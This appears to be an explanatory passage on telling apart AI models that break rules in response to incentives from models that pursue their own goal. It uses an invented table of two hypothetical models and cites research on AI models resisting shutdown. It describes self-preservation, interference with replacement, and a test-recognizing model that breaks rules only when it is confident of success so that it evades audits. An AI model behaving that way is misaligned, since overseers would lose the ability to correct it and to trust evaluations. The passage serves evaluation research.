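A steep slope doesn't reveal why an AI model breaks rules. One model may follow whatever incentive it meets, while another has a goal of its own and breaks rules only when that goal is at stake. Here is an invented example of each:

| Rule-breaking, % | No incentive | Bonus for sales | Bonus for accurate records | Violation would prevent the model's replacement |
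|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI model V | 6 | 40 | 1 | 35 |
| AI model W | 6 | 7 | 6 | 35 |

An experiment that varied only the threat of replacement could not distinguish V from W, but their responses in the other columns differ. V breaks rules when offered a bonus for sales but follows them when the bonus is for accuracy, so a firm can improve V's conduct by rewarding accuracy instead of sales. W ignores both bonuses, so changing them would not change its behavior. The firm would have to keep W away from decisions about W's own future or use another model.

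Mischel and Shoda similarly argue that people's goals are easier to infer from when and where they act than from how often they act. Järviniemi and colleagues give the example of an AI model that resists being shut down. The model may have a general tendency to preserve itself, or the researchers may have built a scenario that could have steered it into almost any behavior. Varying the threat while measuring the same kind of interference helps separate these explanations.

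Järviniemi and colleagues also warn against inferring too much from improved behavior. If a newly trained model stops interfering with shutdown, it may care less about its survival, or it may only have become less willing to interfere with procedures that people have set up. These two possibilities would lead to different behavior if the model faced some other kind of threat. They suggest comparing situations where interference would save the model with situations where it couldn't, since a model that cares about its survival should interfere less when doing so can't save it.

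V can do harm without having a bad goal, because its conduct is only as good as the incentives around it, and many firms reward sales more reliably than accuracy. But because V responds to incentives, a regulator could change what it does at every firm by setting rules about them. W would be harder to manage, and a version of W that also recognized tests might be even harder to detect. If that version broke rules only when it was confident of success, it would have a low level and a flat slope in every audit, and the specification would rank it among the safest models.
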